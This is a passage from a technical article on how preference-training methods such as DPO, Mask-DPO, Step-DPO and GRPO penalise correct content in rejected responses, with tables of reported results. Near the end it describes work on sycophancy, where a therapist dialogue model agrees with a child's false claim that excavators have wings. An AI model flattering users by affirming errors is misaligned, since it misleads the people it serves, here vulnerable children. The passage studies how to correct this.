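3. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected response.
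4. The developer discards a pair if the two answers are identical, if the chosen one has no correct facts, or if the rejected one has no incorrect facts.
5. DPO scores only the correct sentences in the chosen response and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

With $s$ standing for a sentence, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{correct }s\text{ in }y_c} g(s)\;-\sum_{\text{incorrect }s\text{ in }y_r} g(s)\Big]\Big)$$

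The table applies this to the Frankenstein pair, with the Wollstonecraft sentence added to the rejected response. The last column assumes the reference document covers the novel but contains nothing about Shelley's life.

| Text | Plain DPO | Mask-DPO, right labels | Mask-DPO, document silent on her life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein. | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| It was first published in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
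| 1818 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1831 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Birth sentence after 1818 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Birth sentence after 1831 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Her mother was Mary Wollstonecraft. | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the labels are correct, Mask-DPO keeps the penalty on "1831" and removes the penalties on the true sentences. The first sentence gains a coefficient of +1 because the mask removes it only from the rejected response. Mask-DPO therefore acts partly like SFT on the correct sentences of the chosen response.

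The labels cover whole sentences, so they don't protect correct details in a sentence that also contains an error. If the rejected response said "Shelley, born in London in 1797, first published the novel in 1831", the annotator would mark the sentence as incorrect, and training would still penalize the correct birth year. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but note a lack of annotators that can provide them.

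### What happened to the number of correct facts

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. The counts below are totals over the test questions, according to the annotator that also labelled the training data. TDPO is a variant of DPO that also controls how far the model's predictions move at each token.

| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Correct, percent |
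|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.19 |
| DPO | 446.6 | 206 | 68.44 |
| DPO-Positive | 593 | 291 | 67.08 |
| TDPO | 703.6 | 284 | 70.95 |
| Mask-DPO | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.53 |

Plain DPO raised the percentage of correct sentences by 19 points because it more than halved the number of incorrect ones. The number of correct sentences fell slightly. Mask-DPO produced 101 more correct sentences than plain DPO and 45 fewer incorrect ones. DPO-Positive and TDPO produced more correct sentences than Mask-DPO, but also many more incorrect ones.

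The extra correct sentences are weak evidence that the mask preserved facts. The annotator counts a sentence with no factual content as correct, so "I hope this helps" improves the score. Masking also makes such sentences more likely, since training raises their probability in chosen responses and never lowers it in rejected ones. The count is also unstable. When Gu and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature for the training answers from 0.8 to 0.75, the number of correct sentences rose from 547.6 to 733, while the percentage correct fell only to 76.02%.

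FActScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into single facts and checks each one, gives a less flattering picture. The table shows facts per response:

| Training | Test questions, correct | Test questions, incorrect | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.95 | 21.29 | 16.83 | 31.57 |
| DPO | 5.71 | 18.98 | not reported | not reported |
| FactTune | 7.45 | 23.08 | 15.93 | 23.97 |
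| Mask-DPO | 5.90 | 18.59 | 12.16 | 15.24 |

On the test questions, the number of correct facts hardly changed under either DPO or Mask-DPO. The mask's advantage was 2.1 percentage points by this measure and 9.1 by the annotator's own. On biographies, which were not in the training data, Mask-DPO halved the number of errors but also removed more than a quarter of the correct facts. The score still rose from 30.29 to 39.39 percent. FactTune, an earlier method that uses DPO with pairs ranked by FActScore, reached 37.97 percent and kept nearly all the correct facts.

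In one example, the original model was asked what a hei-tiki is and said it was a Māori pendant carved from greenstone and traditionally worn by women. The reference document supports both details. After Mask-DPO, the model mentioned neither and said the exact purpose of the pendant was not well documented. The model may still have known the details but left them out.

The percentage of supported claims can mislead when answers become short. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five other methods and compared them with the same untrained Llama model. The method with the highest percentage of supported claims in biographies made an average of 0.6 claims per response, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

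Gu and colleagues argue that Mask-DPO changed the model's internal knowledge as well as its style. They sampled up to 256 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest share of correct sentences. The trained model scored 94.09 percent, against 80.98 for the original. But the gap was 13.1 points, down from 22.9 with a single answer, and selecting by the share of correct sentences again favors answers that say less.

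The ablation also can't show how much of the improvement came from preventing collateral suppression. The mask removes correct sentences from rejected responses and incorrect sentences from chosen ones, and no run tested only one of these changes. Running each half separately would help distinguish their effects. It would also help to repeat the comparison with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate than the three epochs and $5\times10^{-6}$ used here, since weaker training might leave less damage for a mask to prevent.

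### When the annotator is wrong

The annotator is a separate 7-billion-parameter model. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained it to decide whether a sentence contains a checkable fact, find the relevant passages in a reference document and compare them with the sentence. It chose the right label for 89.55 percent of sentences in its own test set. Its accuracy was 81.54 percent on HaluEval, a dataset from other researchers.

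Sentences that contradict the document and sentences that the document can't confirm get separate labels, but Mask-DPO treats both as incorrect. In the Frankenstein example, the document doesn't mention Shelley's birth, so the mask removes the true sentence about it from the chosen response and leaves it in the rejected one, as the last column of the table shows. Plain DPO raises the sentence's probability in the chosen response, which offsets at least part of the penalty in the rejected one. Mask-DPO removes that offset, so it suppresses a true sentence with the wrong label more than plain DPO does.

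Mislabeling true statements as false may be common. Amatya and colleagues compared the labels of VeriScore, an automatic verifier that uses web search, with human labels on 300 claims. Where the two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. They also found that passages from a person's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Mask-DPO does not use VeriScore as its annotator, but any annotator that relies on a single document will have trouble with true statements that the document leaves out.

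A sentence labeled correct may still state a fact the model doesn't know. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues let the model read the reference document while writing the chosen responses but not the rejected ones. After training, only 39.43 percent of its sentences were correct, down from 49.19 percent. They attribute the drop to the difference between the two prompts. The drop is also consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that learning new facts disturbs old ones, because a mask based on truth still trains the model on every new fact in the chosen response.

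The choice of annotator affects the pairs. Gu and colleagues compared FactTune, which ranks answers by FActScore, with plain DPO on pairs ranked by their own annotator. Plain DPO scored 11.6 points higher, a bigger difference than the mask made.

Sentence labels have also had mixed results in other work. FactAlign, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, adds a sentence-level term to KTO. The released FactAlign model improved on the model it was trained from, but when they trained the Llama model with FactAlign, its biographies averaged 11.7 supported claims, down from 12.0 before training. They ran each method once, with a smaller training budget than the original work, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit. They did not test Mask-DPO, whose gains still need an independent check.

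### Masking the commonest tokens

Frequency-hard DPO, a method published in September 2026, needs no judgement of the facts. The developer counts every token in the first 4,000 training pairs, using both responses, and masks each token type that makes up more than 0.2 percent of the total:

$$M(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f(v)>0.002\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f(v)$ is the share of all response tokens that are of type $v$. The same mask applies to chosen and rejected responses throughout training.

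The argument for the method is that a few common tokens account for most of the overlap between responses without helping to tell them apart. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chat responses, 69 token types make up 55.1 percent of all response tokens and 85.9 percent of the shared token mass. A token's shared mass in each pair of responses is the smaller of its two counts, so "the" contributes 9 if it occurs 12 times in one response and 9 times in the other. This measure counts matching tokens even when the responses have no statements or phrases in common. The concentration is weaker in a version of UltraFeedback, where 50 to 53 token types, depending on the tokenizer, make up about half of the shared mass.

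The common tokens seem to carry little information about preference. A reward model given only those tokens matched human labels 51.7 percent of the time, close to guessing. It matched them 61.4 percent of the time when given only the other tokens, and 56.7 percent when the developers instead deleted the same number of tokens at random. Masking the common tokens also made the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses less similar at every checkpoint measured, which should reduce gradient entanglement.

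The method improved scores for two models:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 50.43 | 7.66 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, frequency mask | 53.06 | 7.89 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 49.72 | 8.43 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, frequency mask | 52.78 | 8.53 | 53.4 |

These gains are modest and depend heavily on the threshold. For the Llama model, masking about 50 token types gave an AlpacaEval score of 53.06, but masking about 25 gave 48.15 and masking about 100 gave 42.70, both below plain DPO. There is no obvious reason why a smaller mask of the same kind should do worse than no mask, so the 0.002 threshold may just happen to suit this data.

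The controls don't establish the cause of the gain either. Masking 50 random types gave about the same score as plain DPO, but random types are mostly rare, so that mask removed far fewer tokens. The paper's full lists of common types for UltraFeedback also include the end-of-response token, which occurs once in each complete response and so passes the 0.2 percent threshold if responses average fewer than 500 tokens. Some of the gain could therefore come from masking that token, which the Llama 3 developers also did.

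### Does a mask on "the" protect facts?

Masking common tokens can't directly protect correct sentences, because the words that state a fact are usually too rare for the mask to cover. For example, the published list for Qwen2.5 covers only the full stop in "Her mother was Mary Wollstonecraft." The name therefore keeps its coefficient of −1.

Masking can work worse for numbers, removing the penalty on a wrong date while keeping it on a correct one. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits years into digits, and its list of masked tokens includes every digit from 0 to 5. The mask therefore removes the digits where 1818 and 1831 first differ, a 1 and a 3, as well as the final 1 of 1831. The opening "18" is the same in both dates and cancels, so the wrong date, 1831, gets no direct penalty. The 7, 9 and 7 of Shelley's true birth year, 1797, are not on the list, so they are still penalized in the rejected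 response.

Masking common words could still help indirectly if it reduces gradient entanglement, because the chosen response and the facts in it may then keep more of their probability. But masking can also strengthen the push on the remaining tokens, including the names and dates in rejected responses. The developers measured the quality of chat answers but not factual recall, so neither effect is known. A developer who tries the method on factual data should at least remove digits from the mask.

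### Learned masks

*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas et al., 2024) uses a mask learned during training. Small networks process the reference model's internal representations of each token at every layer, and a final layer combines their outputs into one number. The mask value is that number, or zero if the number is negative, so some tokens drop out completely and others get a larger or smaller weight. One mask applies to the log-ratios and another to a term that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the reference model's, but the same mask can also be used for both.

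The selection of tokens changes during training. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews, the mask on the log-ratios removed about 80 percent of tokens at first and, in some runs, only 20 percent by the end. An early version with separate networks for chosen and rejected responses overfitted, so the final method uses the same networks for both.

The mask is trained to improve the preference loss without any information about which statements are true, so a true sentence that appears only in rejected responses can help reduce the loss as much as a false one. Christopoulou and colleagues found that the method did well on relevance and variety in summaries but worse on a measure that combines variety with faithfulness to the source. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue with this method averaged 6.65 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 5.74 with DPO and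 7.22 before preference training. The model's scores on the two most knowledge-heavy tests were close to zero under every method, so they can't show whether the mask protected knowledge.

### Choosing a mask and recognising a bad one

If a model repeats itself or stops early, masking the end-of-response token is worth trying first, because it takes almost no extra work and leaves the rest of the preference score unchanged.

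If a recall test shows that facts from rejected responses have become harder to recall, sentence labels suit the problem best. The developer should penalise only sentences that contradict the reference document, and should mask unconfirmed sentences in both responses. This protects true statements that the document omits, but many invented details will go unpenalised because no document mentions them. If those details are the main problem in the data, searching several sources is safer than treating everything unconfirmed as false.

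A limited labelling budget should be spent on a wide range of topics. With a third of the training data, Gu and colleagues reached 69.03 percent using one question on each of 2,682 topics, and 65.04 percent using three questions on each of 894. If sentence labels are too expensive, the F-DPO method of Chaduvula and colleagues needs only one factuality label per response, but it still penalizes the correct sentences in a rejected response that contains an error.

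If responses become longer and more repetitive, this suggests that the mask has removed tokens the model needs to learn from. In *TD-DPO* (2026), masking all shared tokens in both responses increased length and repetition and lowered the main score from 92.31 to 87.91. If the share of correct claims rises while their number falls, the model is probably saying less, so developers should record both, along with how often it declines to answer.

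To measure the effect of labeling mistakes, a person can check a few hundred sentences that the annotator marked as incorrect and pick out the true ones. If their log-probabilities fall much further than those of similar true sentences that the mask protected, the wrong labels are causing collateral suppression. The developer should also plot the likelihood of the masked tokens separately, because the preference score excludes them and would not show a large indirect change. Known errors, such as "1831", should be checked to confirm that they are becoming less likely, since a mask that covers them prevents the model from learning the correction.

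## Handling shared openings and shared reasoning steps

A preference pair needs no mask if its two responses are identical up to the mistake and end soon after it. For example, a developer could cut both Frankenstein responses after the publication date. The shared opening would still cancel out, and the true sentence about Shelley's birth would no longer follow the wrong date. Some methods build their pairs this way. Reinforcement learning doesn't produce such pairs, because the model samples whole answers during training, and right and wrong answers to the same problem often share correct steps.

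### Branching at the first wrong step

In a wrong solution to a mathematical problem, the first error often comes midway, so rejecting the whole solution also penalises the correct steps before it. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, give this as the reason why DPO helps little with long chains of reasoning. Identical steps at the start would cancel, but two solutions sampled separately often differ in wording from early on. Step-DPO puts the same correct steps into the prompt for both sides and compares only the step that comes next:

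$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g(s_c\mid s_{<k})-g(s_r\mid s_{<k})\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_{<k}$ stands for the correct steps, $s_r$ is the first wrong step, and $s_c$ is a correct step in its place. The data comes from three stages:

1. The model solves problems with known answers and numbers its steps. The developer keeps the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order until the first error. That step becomes the rejected one.
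3. The model continues several times from the correct steps. The developer keeps the continuations that reach the right answer, and the first new step becomes the chosen one.

A faulty step can still lead to a right answer, so some chosen steps need checking too. Lai and colleagues prefer steps generated by the model itself to corrections written by a person or GPT-4, because the model gives outside text a much lower probability and has trouble learning it.

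In the Step-DPO example, the chosen and rejected steps both continue from the correct result that $x$ equals −2505 modulo 12. The chosen step divides by 12, gets a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to reach 3. The rejected step adds 12 repeatedly and states that −2505 + 12 × 210 = 30. The correct sum is 15, which would also have led to 3. The rejected step's method is valid and only its arithmetic is wrong, but Step-DPO still penalises the sentence that proposes the method. Step-DPO can therefore still suppress correct content, but within one step instead of a whole solution.

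Moving the shared steps into the prompt makes no difference by itself in plain DPO, where their log-probabilities would cancel anyway, though it would matter in a length-normalised loss such as SimPO. In DPO, the benefit comes from making the openings identical and dropping everything after the error, including any correct working there.

Training on about 10,000 pairs raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7 to 64.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 92.9 to 93.9 percent on GSM8K. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 point on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. Lai and colleagues report that the margin grew more than under plain DPO, but this is weak evidence because a larger margin can accompany worse performance. None of these figures measures whether the correct steps kept their probability. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the idea by having a reward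 model score every step, so training can also use the steps after the first error. The result therefore depends on how well the reward model judges individual steps.

### Diverging at one sentence

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds similar pairs for models that describe images. These models tend to mention objects typical of a scene, such as a sink in a kitchen, even when the image doesn't show them. The team masks such an object in a photograph and keeps the image if the model still mentions the object in at least five of ten descriptions. The model then writes new descriptions one sentence at a time. The two responses in a pair share every sentence up to one point, where the chosen response continues with an accurate sentence and the rejected response continues with one that names at least one object a detection program can't find.

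On Object HalBench, which tests for false objects in descriptions, HII-DPO lowered one error measure for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model from 52.7 to 4.0. SENTINEL, an earlier method that also works sentence by sentence, reached 5.5. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that such narrow pairs preserve the model's factual knowledge, but the evidence is thin. On two general tests of questions about images, a 13-billion-parameter model lost 0.8 points on each after plain DPO, and 0.5 and 0.4 after HII-DPO. The two runs used different data, so the shared opening may not explain even that small difference. A rejected sentence can also name real objects alongside the false one, and the loss penalises them all.

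Another of their experiments paired the same description with the original photograph on the chosen side and with the masked one on the rejected side. Because the words follow different images, the upward and downward pushes on their probability don't have to cancel. Much of the description is still true of the masked photograph. Adding these pairs to SENTINEL's data cut the error measure from 5.5 to 1.5, but scores fell from 78.4 to 77.0 on VQAv2, a general test of questions about images, and from 69.2 to 67.9 on ScienceQA, which tests science questions. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute the drops to more cautious descriptions and to the model losing some of its knowledge. Both are plausible effects of penalising true descriptions, but benchmark scores can't distinguish between them.

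### What a mask on the opening could gain

The solutions in *Marco-o1 v2* come from a search tree, so right and wrong solutions to a problem often begin with identical text. *Marco-o1 v2* masks this text, although its contribution to the plain DPO loss already cancels. It also chooses the wrong solution that shares the shortest opening with the right one, the reverse of Step-DPO's approach. A shorter shared opening leaves more correct steps in the wrong solution after the two diverge, where the loss can penalise them.

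Their full loss has two additions to plain DPO. The first is conservative DPO, which assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. The second is an SFT term on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first two terms depend only on the margin $m$, so the opening cancels in them as well. Only the SFT term acts on the opening, by raising its probability. If the code applies the mask to that term too, it removes this effect. If the term also averages over the unmasked tokens, each of them gets more weight, which would rise from 1/300 to 1/200 for a 300-token response with a 100-token opening. The paper describes the mask as a change to the DPO part, where it should have no effect beyond rounding errors and dropout.

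The developers added their changes one at a time to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training, each row adding to the one above | MATH | Blocksworld (planning puzzles) | Instructions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.4 | 12.4 | 76.6 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Short solutions in the DPO data | 28.0 | 6.8 | 44.7 |
| Conservative DPO | 48.6 | 4.4 | 66.4 |
| SFT term | 48.6 | 8.6 | 78.9 |
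| Mask on the shared opening | 51.0 | 12.6 | 77.2 |

After plain DPO, the model kept reasoning without ever giving an answer on 91 percent of the English instructions. Most of the recovery came from changes made before the mask was added. The mask raised four of the paper's seven scores and lowered three. Its gain on MATH was 12 of 500 problems, which ordinary variation between runs could explain. A developer can test whether a mask like this has any effect by switching off dropout and computing the gradient of one batch with and without the mask. If the two gradients match, the mask is redundant.

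### Solutions rejected for their length

Preference training can also teach a reasoning model to be brief by rejecting correct solutions that are too long, so every statement in a rejected response may be true. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rejects a correct solution if it has at least five more steps than the chosen one and 1.5 times as many tokens. It also rejects wrong solutions that are longer than the chosen one.

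In one example, the problem is to find how much meat 24 hamburgers need if 8 hamburgers need 3 pounds. Both responses divide 3 by 8 to get 0.375 pounds per hamburger, then multiply by 24 to get 9 pounds, in slightly different words. DPO doesn't identify which parts made the rejected solution too long, so it penalises the correct arithmetic as much as the needless checking.

In 1,000 such pairs tracked through DPO training, both responses lost probability in 75.4 percent of pairs and both gained in 21.2 percent. The chosen response gained while the rejected one lost in only 3.4 percent. Under SimPO, the two responses still moved in the same direction in 85.6 percent of pairs. These figures cover whole responses and don't show how much of the fall in probability came from the shared reasoning steps.

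The clearest evidence that the fall matters comes from four versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. All three trained versions used data from a simpler recipe that takes the shortest correct solution as the chosen one:

| Training | MATH accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens per correct MATH answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 54.8 | 3,709 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 90.8 | 54.4 | 1,891 |
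| DPO | 90.4 | 51.3 | 2,777 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 92.8 | 55.8 | 2,373 |

AIME is a harder mathematics competition. The likelihood term recovered the accuracy that DPO had lost and also shortened the answers. SFT alone shortened them further but was less accurate, so imitating short solutions doesn't fully explain the gain. Training on pairs that branch where the longer solution starts repeating itself would also avoid penalising the sound steps before the branch.

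### Shared steps in a group of answers

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), suppose answer $i$ receives the reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group of sampled answers have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Every token in the answer then gets the same advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage raises the token's log-probability, and a negative one lowers it. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group because there is no difference between the answers to compare.

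A model might answer the question "What is 15 percent of 80, plus 7?" four times, starting each answer with "15 percent of 80 is 12." Two answers reach the correct total of 19, while the other two add wrongly and get 18 and 20. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The first step follows the same text in all four answers, so its net coefficient is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The direct updates to its probability cancel, as they do for a shared opening in DPO.

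This works for any number of right answers, because advantages within a group always sum to zero. It fails when only some of the answers share the step, or when the loss averages over each answer's length:

| Case | Net coefficient of the first step |
|---|---|
| All four share it, two are right | 0 |
| All four share it, three are right | 3 × 0.58 − 1.73 = 0 |
| One right answer and both wrong ones share it | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
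| Both right answers and one wrong one share it | 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 |
| All four share it, averaging over length, right answers 20 tokens and wrong ones 40 | 2/20 − 2/40 = +0.05 |
| The same with the lengths swapped | 2/40 − 2/20 = −0.05 |

In the third case, the other right answer might begin "10 percent of 80 is 8." GRPO then makes the model less likely to begin with 15 percent, although that step is true. Over many groups, the net effect on a step depends on whether answers containing it are right more often than average. If 40 percent of them are right and the overall rate is 50 percent, training makes the step less likely, even if it is true. This can improve accuracy by steering the model to an easier route.

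Published formulas for GRPO's loss differ, so developers should check which version their code uses. Some average over each answer's length, while others divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which preserves the cancellation on shared tokens. GRPO also clips its updates, so the pushes on a shared token may not cancel fully when developers take several steps on the same answers. Once the token's probability has risen past the limit, say to 1.2 times its old value, clipping removes the upward pushes from right answers but not the downward pushes from wrong ones.

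Steps with the same meaning but different wording, or the same wording after different text, need not cancel in any version.

### Lazy likelihood displacement

Even when the direct updates to shared text cancel out, training on the unshared text in wrong answers can still keep correct answers from becoming more likely, because both depend on the same parameters. Deng, Ren and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, call this lazy likelihood displacement, where an update improves the objective but the correct answers lose probability or barely gain any.

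To measure it, they sampled eight answers to each math problem in a set and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers. They tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In one, correct answers became less likely for a large share of the problems. In the other two, the likelihood of correct answers rose very little for many problems.

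Removing the penalties on wrong answers made the correct answers' gains several times larger for many of these problems, but smaller for some. It isn't a good fix, because after full training a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8 percent on five benchmarks without the penalties and 41.1 percent with them.

On the problems with the smallest gains, the wrong answers were almost right. In one case, the model solved the problem but wrote the answer in the wrong format, so the whole solution counted as wrong. Another problem was to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong answer lists the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes along with the wrong count.

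### NTHR

Their remedy, the negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens in wrong answers that do the most damage to right ones. Each token $t$ in a wrong answer gets a score:

$$s_t=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\alpha_{ik,t}\,\langle h_{ik},h_t\rangle$$

The sums run over every token $k$ of every correct answer $i$ in the group. The vectors $h$ are the model's internal representations of the text before each token, and $\alpha$ measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. Each term has the same form as the inner product of two token gradients in the analysis of gradient entanglement, so penalising a token with a high score should lower the likelihood of the correct answers.

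NTHR computes the same kind of score for tokens in the correct answers, averages it within each answer, and multiplies the lowest average by a scale factor to set a threshold. Tokens in wrong answers that score above this threshold get only a fraction $\eta$ of their penalty. In the test with single updates, Deng, Ren and colleagues set $\eta$ to zero, and correct answers gained more than under GRPO for every problem. Removing the penalty from an equal number of random tokens helped much less, so the score does identify the tokens whose penalties hold back correct answers.

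The evidence for better accuracy is weaker. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column leaves out AIME and AMC, whose scores move in steps of 3.3 and 2.5 points because they have only 30 and 40 questions:

| Model and training data | GRPO | NTHR | Change | Change without AIME and AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 11.7 | 12.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 27.0 | 28.5 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
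| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1 | 41.9 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.8 | 39.6 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9 | 36.3 | +2.4 | −1.2 |

NTHR raised the average in all five runs, but the largest gain comes entirely from five more correct answers on AMC and one more on AIME. On the three larger benchmarks, NTHR did slightly better in three runs and worse in two. NTHR clearly reduces lazy likelihood displacement, but it is uncertain whether this makes models noticeably better at mathematics.

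NTHR needs no labels for individual steps, so it takes less work than finding the first error. However, it selects tokens by their similarity to the correct answers, not by whether they are true, so a true statement that appears in no correct answer could keep its full penalty. It also needs at least one correct answer in the group.

### Collapse in search agents

Shared steps seem to do more harm in models that learn to use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions by writing queries and reading the results. The loss excludes the retrieved text, which stays in the model's context. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 training steps, and the reward dropped to zero.

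In one run, the likelihood of correct answers gave an early warning of collapse, while the reward showed no problem until shortly before it. The likelihood hardly changed at first, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. After that, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradients grew very large and training collapsed.

During this decline, wrong answers came to resemble right ones. The team counted the first query in a wrong answer as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a query in a right answer. By step 140, about 60 percent of wrong answers began with a correct query. By then, the likelihood of the first query had fallen faster than that of the next action, and the model eventually began to write nonsense.

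Deng, Li and colleagues describe how each drop in likelihood makes the next one larger. This fits the logit calculation, since a less likely token has a larger gradient. They also found that retrieved text, which the model would not have written, lowers the likelihood of whatever follows it, and that this effect grows with each search.

The overlap alone doesn't show that GRPO penalised correct queries directly. If every answer in a group opened with the same query, the updates to that query would cancel, because this version of the loss divides by the total number of tokens. GRPO could penalise a correct query directly only if some answers in the group contained it and others didn't, or if the queries differed in wording but found the same documents. Otherwise, the damage must come through the shared parameters.

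LLDS, a proposed repair, adds a penalty when an action in a correct answer becomes less likely than it was before the update. The penalty counts only the tokens that lost probability. In one comparison, plain GRPO collapsed at about step 200. With a penalty weight of 0.01, training lasted until about step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 it didn't collapse. Average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 35.0 to 48.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter base model and from 39.6 to 48.3 percent for the instruction-tuned version. The GRPO figures come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain may reflect longer training.

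Preventing the fall in likelihood kept training stable, which is good evidence that the fall contributes to the collapse. It is weaker evidence about shared queries in particular, because the penalty protects every part of a correct answer and also limits how much the model can change.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Wrong answers contain much that is worth keeping. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to imitate 19,000 wrong solutions did much better on AIME problems than the standard instruction-tuned version, though worse than a model trained on correct solutions. If penalising wrong answers mainly destroyed sound reasoning, training a model only by penalising them should be disastrous.

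But Zhu, Xia and colleagues, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found that penalising wrong answers can work well by itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on 7,500 problems, with eight fresh answers to each problem in a batch. One run learned only from right answers and another only from wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in one attempt or in 256:

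| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained only on wrong answers solved nearly as many problems on one attempt as a model trained with GRPO. Given 256 attempts, it could still solve almost every MATH problem, as the untrained model could. A model trained only on right answers lost some of that ability, probably because training concentrated probability on solutions it had already found.

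This result is surprising because nothing offsets the penalty on a shared step when training ignores right answers. In the example with 15 percent of 80, the correct first step would have a coefficient of −2. Zhu, Xia and colleagues point out that routine correct steps lose little probability because the model is already confident in them. Squeezing can also help a model that is already good at mathematics, because its next most likely outputs are often right. The penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

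Sampling fresh answers also helps protect correct steps, because a step that becomes rare appears in fewer wrong answers and is penalised less often. In an ordinary DPO dataset, the rejected responses are fixed, so every pass penalises the same text again. The result is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning than about DPO. It also concerns only mathematical accuracy in Qwen models, and a model could solve more problems while forgetting facts that the benchmarks don't test.

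Removing near-correct answers from the training data could also make training less effective. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found on multiple-choice questions that plausible wrong answers influenced learning more than other wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone did little to make the plausible wrong ones less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, for use as training data. The most instructive wrong answers may therefore also contain the most correct content that training could suppress. If someone can locate the error, branching at that point lets a developer use these answers without penalising the correct steps before it.

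## Weighting each token's share of the penalty

Branching at the mistake requires someone to find it, and a mask requires a yes-or-no decision about every token. Token weighting lets a developer reduce the penalty on a doubtful token without removing the penalty entirely. The margin has the same form as with a mask, but the weights can take values other than zero and one. If a token in the shared opening has weight $w_c$ in the chosen response and $w_r$ in the rejected one, its net coefficient is $w_c-w_r$.

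Each method below computes token weights from a signal such as matching text or similar gradients, not from labels of whether the content is true. It therefore protects true content only to the extent that the signal correlates with truth.

### Matching text

*TD-DPO*, from July 2026, tries to correct sycophancy in dialogue models that act as therapists for autistic children. For example, a child says that excavators have wings, and the model agrees. GPT-4o marked the sycophantic words in 503 such answers, and they made up 43 percent of the characters on average, so more than half of a typical bad answer was harmless.

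The preference pairs differ by as few words as possible:

1. GPT-4.1 takes a real dialogue and replaces the child's last reply with a factual error or an evasion.
2. The therapist model answers.
3. If GPT-4.1 judges the answer sycophantic, that answer becomes the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 corrects it with minimal edits to make the chosen one. If the answer is sound, it becomes the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 spoils it with minimal edits.

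An expert removed the faulty pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing. The responses are very short, about 13 to 17 Chinese characters.

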